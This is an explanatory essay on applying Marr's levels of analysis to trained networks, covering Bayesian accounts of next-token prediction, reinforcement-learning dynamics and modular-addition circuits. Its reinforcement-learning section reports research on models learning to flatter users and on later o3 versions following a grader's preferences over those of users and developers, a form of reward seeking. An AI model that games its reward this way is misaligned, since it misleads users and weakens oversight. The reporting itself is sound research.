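# Computational-level and implementation-level questions about trained neural networks

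## Marr's three levels and what they mean for a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large collection of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the program does well on a set of examples. The finished network may translate text or write software. Its makers can print out every number in it, yet they often cannot explain how it works.

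Explaining a trained network can mean describing what function it computes and why that function suits its task, what steps it uses to compute the function, or which of its parts carry out those steps. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1982) separated these questions for brains and all other information-processing machines in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*. The distinction matters for artificial networks because engineers often replace them, sometimes with a network of a different design, and some explanations may apply to the new network better than others. It also bears on whether a network's outputs are enough to show that it has a goal or deceives its users.

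### The cash register

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level one asks what the register does and why. It adds. As for why it adds and does not, say, multiply, Marr listed four rules that shoppers expect a bill to obey:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
- The order of the goods makes no difference to the total.
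- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

In algebra these are the rule for zero, commutativity, associativity and the existence of inverses. Marr held that these rules define addition, so addition is what the register should compute.

The four rules also hold for arithmetic on a clock face, so they don't single out ordinary addition. A register that went back to zero after £99.99 would obey all of them. Ruling it out requires a further rule, for instance that a one-penny item always raises the total by exactly one penny. Adding this rule is easy and doesn't change the method of explanation, which is to state the function and then derive it from what the task demands. But an argument from the task can be consistent with more than one function, and the missing rule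 may be much harder to spot for a network.

The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce the function. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice affects which tasks are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The implementation level concerns the physical system that represents the digits and performs the steps. A modern cash register uses transistors, but a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure.

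Many readers of Marr keep the "what" at the top level and drop the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, think this loses the best part, because asking why leads the researcher to look at the machine's environment. One of their examples is a group of brainstem cells that helps to steer the eyes. The cells receive eye-velocity signals and send out eye-position signals, so they compute an integral. They need to integrate because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity over time. Cells that factorised the incoming numbers would send the eye to the wrong place. Theorists also reasoned in the other direction, inferring from the physics of the eye that the cells must be integrating.

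Marr makes the same point with the example of bird flight. Someone who studies only feathers will not understand flight, but the shape of the feathers starts to make sense once they know some aerodynamics.

Bechtel and Shagrir also distinguish Marr from researchers who build Bayesian models of the mind, which treat thinking as correct reasoning with probabilities. These researchers describe the function a system should compute and assume that the real system comes close, whereas Marr wanted to describe the function it does compute, even if in idealised form. With a trained network, it is easy to confuse the two functions because its makers know exactly what they trained it to do, but what it actually computes is a separate factual question.

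### The parts of a trained network

A network consists of simple units, often called neurons, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. When the network receives an input, each unit produces a number, called its activation, that varies with the input.

The architecture is the network's fixed design, which includes the kinds of units, the number of layers, and the connections between them. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier in the text to each later position. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read a text in order and keep a running summary of it. Two networks with the same architecture can behave in unrelated ways if their weights differ.

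A training objective is the score that training is meant to improve. For language models it is mainly next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one; a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. Companies usually then train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers.

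A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off or altering its parts and checking whether the behaviour changes. Single units are poorly suited to this work because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. The descriptions matched the activity of more than 1,000 neurons well, but not that of the vast majority. Circuit researchers therefore often work with features, patterns of activity across many units that correspond to one recognisable concept.

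A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that receives the activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and predicts the word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and a powerful enough probe may simply learn the parts of speech on its own.

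### Describing the training and describing the result

Researchers have applied Marr's levels to machine learning in two ways that are easy to mix up.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied them to learning systems as engineers design them. Their first case is the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The Bellman equation puts this in mathematical form. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and playing well from then on; then

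Q(s, a) = the average of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the situation that follows, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a number below one that makes distant rewards count for less. At the algorithmic level the program uses Q-learning: after each move it shifts its estimate of Q a little towards the right-hand side. Other procedures aim at the same goal. At the implementation level Hamrick and Mohamed put the neural network that stores the estimates, along with its architecture and the memory of past moves from which it learns.

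Distinguishing Marr's levels helps with arguments that would otherwise go unresolved. Critics have complained that the deep Q-network, when it plays Breakout, does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed find two complaints in this, which an engineer would answer quite differently. The first concerns the goal, since the designers asked for points and not for knowledge of objects. The second is that this type of network may be bad at representing separate objects.

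But none of this explains what a particular trained network has learned. Davies and Khakzar argue that without some way of interpreting the finished network, we can give only trivial answers about it: its representations are lists of numbers, and its algorithm is the series of calculations that leads from input to output. These answers are true of every network with the same architecture, including one with random weights.

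In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) applied Marr's levels to the trained network itself, the use that matters for questions about what a model computes and how.

| Level | Question about a finished language model | What Ku and colleagues would study |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does it solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | The training objective, and departures from ideal answers |
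| Algorithmic | What representations and processes approximate the solution? | Systematic errors, similarity judgements, hidden associations |
| Implementation | What in the network realises them? | Units, circuits and patterns of activity |

Research on trained networks offers an example at each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, GPT-4's stated probabilities broke rules of probability theory in a consistent way. One such rule is that the probability of an event and the probability of its not happening must sum to one. At the algorithmic level, models that take images as well as text find a distinctive object in a crowd with high accuracy, but do worse as the crowd grows if only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, distinguishes the target. People show a similar pattern, which suggests that the models process many items at once and mix up features that the items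 share. At the implementation level, researchers use activation patching, which replaces the activations at one place in the network to see how the output changes. They have used it to identify induction heads, small components that help a model continue a pattern it has met earlier in the same text.

Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, as do He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. Davies and Khakzar treat the search for circuits as the study of algorithms. Keller and Eisenmann agree that circuits are algorithmic, and reserve the implementation level for single neurons. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *three levels for large language model cognition*, also places circuits at the algorithmic level, but reserves the implementation level for processors and memory chips.

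The disagreement is less deep than it looks, because a finding about a circuit usually contains two claims. For example, Keller and Eisenmann report a result from work on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This claim is algorithmic because it describes the steps. The researchers also identified the features that represent Texas and traced how they feed into the answer. That is a claim about implementation, since it concerns which parts of the network carry out the steps. Either claim could be right even if the other is wrong. Most of the disagreement disappears if each claim is assigned to a level separately, without trying to assign the word "circuit" to one. The hardware is below both levels, and moving a model to different chips leaves its weights the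 same and changes little beyond rounding errors.

### One function, many algorithms

Many algorithms can usually compute the same function, and each algorithm can be implemented in many ways. For example, one can add 48 and 27 in columns with a carry, or count up 27 from 48, and get 75 either way. Marr mentions a standard procedure for never losing at noughts and crosses, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman implemented in a working machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

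Some textbook cases are looser than this. Cooper and Peebles, in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), use the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person could work out every expected value, imagine a few outcomes and average them, or just pick the option whose most likely outcome is best. Strictly speaking, the two shortcuts compute slightly different functions, which usually but not always give the same choice as the full calculation. Anyone comparing two networks has to know whether they compute the same function by different steps or merely similar functions. Researchers have described a "clock" and a "pizza" algorithm in small networks that learn modular addition, a well-studied case.

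Because different networks can compute the same function (many-to-one realisation), answers about the function should stay true for longer than answers about circuits. If an old network and its replacement compute the same function, whatever is true of that function applies to both. A description of the old network's steps may also fit the new one, but a list of the units that carry out those steps almost certainly won't, since unit 512 in one network has no particular relation to unit 512 in the other.

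This hypothesis could be wrong in two ways. First, the replacement might not compute the same function. It could match the old network on the training examples but differ elsewhere, and then the computational-level answer would change too. Second, the steps might carry over more often than logic alone suggests. Marr himself observed that hardware favours some algorithms over others. Connections are plentiful in a brain, with about ten thousand per nerve cell, which suits methods that do many things at once. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that computing with networks of simple units greatly restricts the algorithms a brain can learn, and that artificial networks sometimes arrive at algorithms like the brain's, and even at similar single neurons. Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from cell biology, in which two components that suppress each other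 can form a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has dropped well below that strength. Models of gene networks show this behaviour over a broad range of conditions, whatever the two components are, so this knowledge about organisation carries over well from one system to another. The hypothesis therefore needs testing on actual pairs of networks.

### The full function and tested behaviour

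A network's full function is its output for every possible input, whether or not anyone has tried that input. For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token. Tested behaviour is the finite part of the full function that someone has observed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 different texts of 1,000 tokens, so testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them. The cash register that goes back to zero after £99.99 has the same problem on a small scale. A shop whose customers never spent £100 could use it for years and believe that it does ordinary addition.

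Two questions about any property of a network now come apart.

A network's full function determines a property if two networks that give identical outputs on every possible input could not differ in that property. Two such networks could not differ in whether a certain phrase makes them produce insulting replies, so the full function determines that. But they could reach their outputs by different steps, just as one cash register might add by carrying digits and another by counting upwards.

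Testing may fail to reveal a property even when the network's full input-output function determines whether the network has it. If only one twenty-token phrase makes a network produce insults, that response is part of the full function, but testers could try millions of inputs without finding the phrase. Conversely, an engineer can discover how a cash register adds by opening it, although no bill it prints would show this. Arguments about goals and deception tend to conflate whether the full function determines a property with whether testing can reveal it.

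Psychologists can learn about algorithms from behaviour because different algorithms fail in different ways under hard conditions. For example, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for how the brain combines the images from two eyes. Both fit the same computational theory, but experiments on human vision counted against the earlier one. In a network, however, the failures are also outputs, and so part of the full function. An experiment that observed only outputs could not distinguish two networks that agreed on every input, including their mistakes.

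### The case against the levels

The neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow disagree about whether the scheme is helpful. They debated it at a symposium on Marr's legacy, and both later published their cases. Lengyel (2024) argues in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* that it is still valuable. Pillow (2024), who used to teach it enthusiastically, argues in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* that neuroscience should stop treating it as the default.

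Pillow objects to giving the computational level priority. Marr advised researchers to understand the problem first and look at the hardware afterwards. This has worked on easy problems. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed how an animal could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence of such a circuit. Marr's order has not worked on hard problems such as vision, where his own approach led to dead ends and networks trained on large datasets overtook it. Meanwhile, neuroscientists discovered grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, without any theory having predicted them. This is a good argument about where to start, but whoever finds a grid cell will still want to know what it is for, which is a computational-level question.

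His objection about separability is stronger for artificial networks. In a digital computer, the task of sorting a list is clearly distinct from the quicksort procedure, but in a deep network the architecture and the learning rule often determine what the network can do at all. Pillow quotes Tony Movshon's remark that for someone who thinks "the connection is the computation", Marr is simply wrong. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and He and colleagues accept that each level constrains the others. Yet Marr himself allowed for some dependence, calling the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Researchers can measure how loosely they are coupled in trained networks by training different architectures on one task and comparing what they learn, which requires keeping the questions at each level separate. Cooper and Peebles make the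 related point that one can rarely infer the steps from the goal, and that knowing where and when activity occurs reveals little without a theory of what it represents.

Pillow also thinks the classification is arbitrary. He says recurrent networks could belong to any of the levels depending on how one frames the problem, and other authors have proposed anything from two levels to seven. This criticism is probably fair when the scheme is used to classify whole research programmes, but the scheme works better for single claims. For example, "this network keeps a count of open brackets" is about steps, and "these forty units hold the count" is about parts. Some claims are about both and are best split into separate claims.

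*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) calls the appeal to Marr a "rhetorical escape hatch". When evidence about neurons goes against a model, its defenders can reply that the model was only ever about the computational level. Anyone who says that a language model "really" performs Bayesian inference can make the same reply. They can rule it out by stating in advance which function the network is supposed to compute, and on which inputs its outputs would differ if it computed something else.

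## Predicting what a network computes from its training objective and data

Researchers can often use a network's training objective and data to work out what function it would compute if its training were ideal. They can do this before running the network and then compare the function with the network's outputs, which gives them a computational-level account without examining the network's internals.

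### The ideal next-token predictor

Suppose each training sequence has a hidden cause, θ (theta), such as the language of a text, its author, or the urn from which someone is drawing coloured balls. If c is the context (the tokens so far) and q(y | c) is the probability that the network gives to y as the next token, the training penalty is −log q(y | c). Training lowers the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy.

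The function with the lowest possible cross-entropy is the posterior predictive. This is the prediction made by averaging over all hypotheses about θ, each weighted by its probability given the context:

q\*(y | c) = Σ p(y | θ, c) · p(θ | c), summed over θ.

The result is well known, and Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state it for tasks that a network has to infer from examples in its context. The proof takes a few lines. Fix a context, write p for the true probability of each next token, and assume that every token has some chance of coming next. The average penalty for using q exceeds the average penalty for using p by

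Σ p · log(p/q) = −Σ p · log(q/p) ≥ −Σ p · (q/p − 1) = Σ p − Σ q = 0.

The inequality holds because log z ≤ z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. So q = p is the only optimum. This is true for each context separately, so the best network outputs the true probability p(y | c) in every context. Splitting that probability by the possible values of θ gives the formula above.

One of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks shows how exact such a prediction can be. Each sequence uses a new secret code that pairs twenty symbols with twenty partners. The network sees the pairs one at a time and has to guess the partner of a symbol it hasn't met yet. After fifteen pairs, five partners remain, and the ideal predictor gives each of them 20%. Training used only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, so a network can't succeed by memorising them. They found that small transformers came within about a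 thousandth of a bit of the ideal uncertainty, though some other architectures fell well short on some tasks. They present this as a finding about the function the network computes, which leaves open whether the network also has to represent the probabilities of the hypotheses internally.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can compute any function. With a finite training set, a flexible enough network can lower its penalty further by memorising chance features of the sample. A small network may be unable to compute the posterior predictive, and even if some setting of its weights would compute it, training may not find that setting.

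The theorem also doesn't apply to contexts that never occur in training, because a network's outputs there don't affect the average penalty. A network could match the posterior predictive on all of its training distribution and behave in any way elsewhere, like the cash register that nobody has used for totals above £99.99.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

The posterior predictive depends on which hypotheses it averages over. Suppose every training sequence is drawn from one of two urns, one with 80% red balls and 20% blue, the other with 20% red and 80% blue. Someone draws eight balls with replacement, and all eight are red. What is the probability that the next one is red?

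Suppose a predictor assigns equal prior probability to these two urns and none to any others. Each red ball is four times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so eight red balls favour that urn by 4^8, or 65,536, to one. This makes the mostly red urn practically certain, and the predictor's answer is 0.80. A predictor that instead assigns equal prior probability to every proportion of red from 0 to 1 uses the formula (reds + 1)/(draws + 2), which gives 9/10 = 0.90.

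| Balls drawn so far | Only the two training urns | Any proportion of red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 red | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 600 red, 400 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The last row is what we would expect from a new urn with 60% red balls. The predictor built around the training urns never learns this proportion, however many balls it is given, because none of its hypotheses is an urn with 60% red balls.

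*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls these the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor averages over the tasks in the training set, and the generalising predictor averages over the wider population that the experimenters drew those tasks from. By the theorem, a network trained on two urns should end up as the memorising predictor, because that predictor has the lower penalty on the training data. Earlier experiments found that transformers often learn to generalise instead, and sometimes lose that ability later in training.

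To find out why, Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers from scratch in three settings:

- Balls and urns, as above but with more colours. The network predicts the next ball.
- Linear regression. The network sees inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule with some noise, and predicts the output for a new input.
- Classification. The network sees a series of labelled items and then a noisy copy of one of them without its label, which it has to supply.

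In each setting they varied the number of training tasks, D, and the number of training steps, N, and compared the transformer's outputs with those of both predictors. The transformer behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, it started out close to the generalising predictor and moved towards the memorising one as training continued.

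Their explanation treats training itself as a process of weighing up the two predictors. It rests on two assumptions about neural networks: that more training brings diminishing returns, and that networks favour simple solutions. From these they derive a formula for η, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

L_G and L_M are the average penalties of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities, defined as the length of the shortest program that implements each one. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues ran each predictor's code and data through several compression programs and used the smallest compressed size as their estimate. They fitted the free parameters α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs. The forecast for the transformer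 is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorising predictor and the rest on the generalising one.

The formula accounts for the odd order of training, in which the network generalises first and memorises later. The memorising predictor is complex because it has to store every task. Early on N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the formula favours the simpler generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower penalty counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity.

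Wurgaft and colleagues never used the transformers' weights and fitted only three parameters per setting, yet their forecasts were very accurate, including for combinations of N and D that they had left out of the fitting. In linear regression, the forecasts explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs. In classification, they agreed with the transformer 92% of the time on average, and for balls and urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97.

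The formula also led to a new prediction. Setting η to zero gives the training time N\* at which a network switches from generalising to memorising:

N\* = [log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ · (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

The exponent is greater than one. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the switching time. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, so the switching time should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did in the urn experiments, although the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve. With enough tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same outputs, so L_G − L_M approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

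This is about the best computational-level account of a trained network so far, but its scope is narrow. Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings where two candidate predictors account for nearly all of the network's behaviour, and their formula covers only sequences like those in training. The account also depends on the architecture. Widening the transformer's internal layers made it memorise more, which appeared in the formula as a smaller β. The candidate functions came from the data alone, but which one a network computed at a given moment depended partly on its size.

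### Can a Bayesian account fit anything?

A researcher who is free to choose the hypotheses and their starting probabilities (the prior) can make almost any behaviour look like ideal reasoning. Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this complaint about Bayesian psychology in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). Defenders such as Nick Chater and Thomas Griffiths replied that the Bayesian framework is a language for writing models, and that researchers test the particular models written in it.

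The claim that a trained network "is Bayesian" has no content unless we specify the hypotheses, because every language model is perfectly Bayesian for some choice of them. Any network that outputs next-token probabilities defines a probability for every possible sequence. If that distribution is the only hypothesis, the network's outputs are exactly the posterior predictive, even if its weights are random.

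A Bayesian explanation is informative when researchers have independent grounds for the hypotheses they choose. Researchers who study networks have an advantage over psychologists because they made the training data; Wurgaft and colleagues, for example, knew which urns their transformers had been trained on. They had less independent support for assuming that the transformers are biased towards simple predictors. Earlier researchers had called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because it isn't ideal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is ideal given a strong enough bias towards simplicity. Jones and Love objected to this kind of argument, and on its own it would prove little. The formula deserves more credit because Wurgaft and colleagues used it to predict results in untried conditions, and those predictions could have failed.

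Matching predictions don't establish which prior a network has learned. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) shows how different priors can lead to the same prediction. If a coin has come up heads 5 times in 32 tosses, a uniform prior gives a probability of 6/34, or about 0.18, that the next toss is heads. This is only the mean of the posterior, the distribution over the coin's possible biases after the tosses. A posterior concentrated near 0.18 would give the same prediction as a widely spread one with the same mean.

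They solve this by having the transformer generate many long continuations of the sequence. The share of heads in each continuation is one draw from the posterior that the transformer has in effect learned, so the shares vary more when the posterior is broader. Starting from an empty sequence gives the prior in the same way. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the prior and posterior recovered this way were both close to the exact ones. The method uses only the transformer's outputs. A single prediction could not distinguish the narrow posterior from the broad one, but the full input-output function does, because it includes the predictions for every continuation.

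### Embers of autoregression

Predictions from the training objective are rougher for large language models, because nobody can list the hypotheses behind the text of the internet. The best-known prediction comes from McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2024); autoregression is another name for next-token prediction. As Ku and colleagues recount, the paper predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter.

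GPT-4's results matched the prediction. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When decoding a message in a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.

Bayes' rule explains the pattern. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to how well the answer fits the question, multiplied by how common the answer is. Suppose a coded message decodes to "the cat ate the lamp", and a model's imperfect decoding favours "lamp" over "lamb" by ten to one. If the sentence with "lamb" is a hundred times more common, the model will favour "lamb" by ten to one and get the message wrong. A model that decoded perfectly would rule out "lamb" however common that sentence was.

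The objective alone predicts the direction in which an imperfect model will err, but not the errors themselves, since an ideal predictor wouldn't make them. This suggests that the effect should shrink as models improve, and it did in a follow-up by McCoy and colleagues. They tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was a likely one.

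Ku and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning has a related effect on choices between gambles. Models that reasoned first almost always picked the gamble with the highest average payoff, while models that answered at once were erratic and sometimes ignored the odds completely. Anyone predicting what a model computes therefore has to specify whether the function maps the question to the next token or to the answer at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

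GPT-4 and o1 are old models, and their scores are of historical interest. The experiment's design is still useful. It keeps the task the same, changes only how common the right answer is, and tests whether accuracy changes.

### Word probabilities without a theory

A language model outputs a list of probabilities, and some work in the psychology of reading has treated that list as the computational-level account. According to Surprisal Theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to −log p, where p is the word's probability in its context. This is the same quantity as the training penalty. Psychologists now mostly take p from a language model, and often treat one model as interchangeable with another. They justify this by arguing that the formula involves only the word and its context, and so requires no assumptions about internal representations.

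Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) disagree in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They collected about 52,000 endings that people had given to 3,085 unfinished sentences, and compared how common each ending was with its probability under three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa. The best correlation was only 0.45. They also decoded each model's intermediate layers as if they were the last one, to see how its predictions developed. In Pythia, the probabilities of people's endings rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply at the very end.

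The layer-by-layer results are weaker evidence than Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suggest. Two networks can differ in their middle layers and still compute the same function, so that difference doesn't count against a claim about the computational level. Differences between the functions matter more, and these networks have them too. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, which is high but leaves room for disagreement about particular words. RoBERTa has a different training objective, which is to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. An unfinished sentence with a blank at the end is therefore an unusual input for it, and the theorem about next-token prediction doesn't apply to RoBERTa.

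Their main conclusion holds for a simpler reason. A table of word probabilities gives some of the function's values without explaining them, so it lacks Marr's "why". Wurgaft and colleagues also had tables of outputs, but they compared those outputs with two predictors they had derived from the task.

### After reinforcement learning

Most language models that people use are also trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This objective is to maximise the average reward, so the cross-entropy theorem no longer describes the ideal outcome.

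In one common version there is a similar theorem. Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π the new model's, they maximise

average reward − β · average of log(π/π₀),

where both averages are over the new model's answers, and β (unrelated to the β in the formula for η) sets the size of the penalty. The inequality that proved the cross-entropy theorem also gives the solution here: the best π is proportional to π₀ · e^(reward/β). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose that two answers to a maths question are equally correct, one in prose and one in verse, and the original model is a thousand times more likely to write prose. The ideal new model is still a thousand times more likely to write prose, because the reward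 was the same for both.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine reasoning models with the models they came from. It tests hybrids that combine the original model's own mechanisms with a classifier that selects when to apply each one. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have changed how often the models used abilities they already had.

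Without the penalty, we can predict much less from the objective. Cross-entropy has a single best function on the training distribution, but different models can all earn the maximum reward. If the grader checks only whether sums are correct, a model that gets them right earns the same reward whether or not it also flatters the user. Predicting which of these models training will produce requires knowing how training changes the model along the way.

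Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this change with an equation from evolutionary biology. A trait is any property that one can score in an answer, such as flattery. Let s be the score of an answer, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω · Δs.

The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if answers with more of the trait gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. This can happen even if the grader rewards only correctness, as long as flattering answers tend to be correct more often than the others.

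In the second term, Δs is the change in an answer's own score. This term is zero for traits of outputs, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when the trait is a pattern of activations, because the updated network may have different activations for the same answer. Soubki and colleagues avoided this complication by freezing the part of the network that they measured.

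One test of the equation used a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely matched the measured changes in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model during training. This agreement is to be expected, because the equation follows from the definition of an average and holds for any update. Calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update, so the equation only divides up a change that has already happened. Predicting the change would require knowing in advance which answers will gain probability.

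Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to get closer to prediction. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, so varied training should favour it over a trick that passes only one kind of coding test. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis, and adds that the rarer such reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. If initial rarity and training variety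 are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary beyond which it takes over is close to a straight line.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a single replication by one person, on a different model. Both models were trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, so if both results hold up, knowing that a model was trained this way isn't enough to predict whether it will come to follow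 its grader's preferences over those of its users or developers.

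## One function, several algorithms: networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to zero at a fixed number n. The answer, written (a + b) mod n, is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. On a clock face, n is 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

Researchers have analysed small networks trained on modular addition in more detail than almost any others. With n = 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so an experimenter can test them all, and nobody disputes which sums the networks get right. Researchers have still disagreed for years about whether two networks that add perfectly use the same algorithm.

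### Numbers on a circle

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. During training it learns an embedding for each symbol, which is a list of numbers that later layers can work with. In many trained networks, part of the embedding places the inputs at equal intervals around a circle:

a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n.

The whole number k is the frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30° and the circle is an ordinary clock face. With k = 5, each step is 150°, so 0 and 1 are far apart while 0 and 5 are neighbours. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

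Circles suit modular addition because adding numbers becomes adding angles, and a full turn returns to the start, just as the sum returns to zero at n.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the possible sums with n = 113. From its weights and activations they worked out an algorithm that others later named the clock:

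1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. Give each candidate answer c the score
   cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c).
4. Add up the scores from all the circles and choose the candidate with the highest total.

On a clock face, 7 and 8 are at 210° and 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is 90° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 3. The score of each possible answer is the cosine of the angle between its position and 90°, so the score is cos 0° = 1 for 3, cos 30° ≈ 0.87 for 4, and cos 180° = −1 for 9, on the opposite side.

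One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the margin between the right answer and its neighbours is tiny when n is large. With n = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

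Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything except those five reduced the average penalty by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a single-frequency formula, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged.

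In its first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training sums and failed on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance hardly changed on either set, but internally it gradually shifted from memorised answers to the clock algorithm. Then accuracy on the unseen sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### The pizza algorithm

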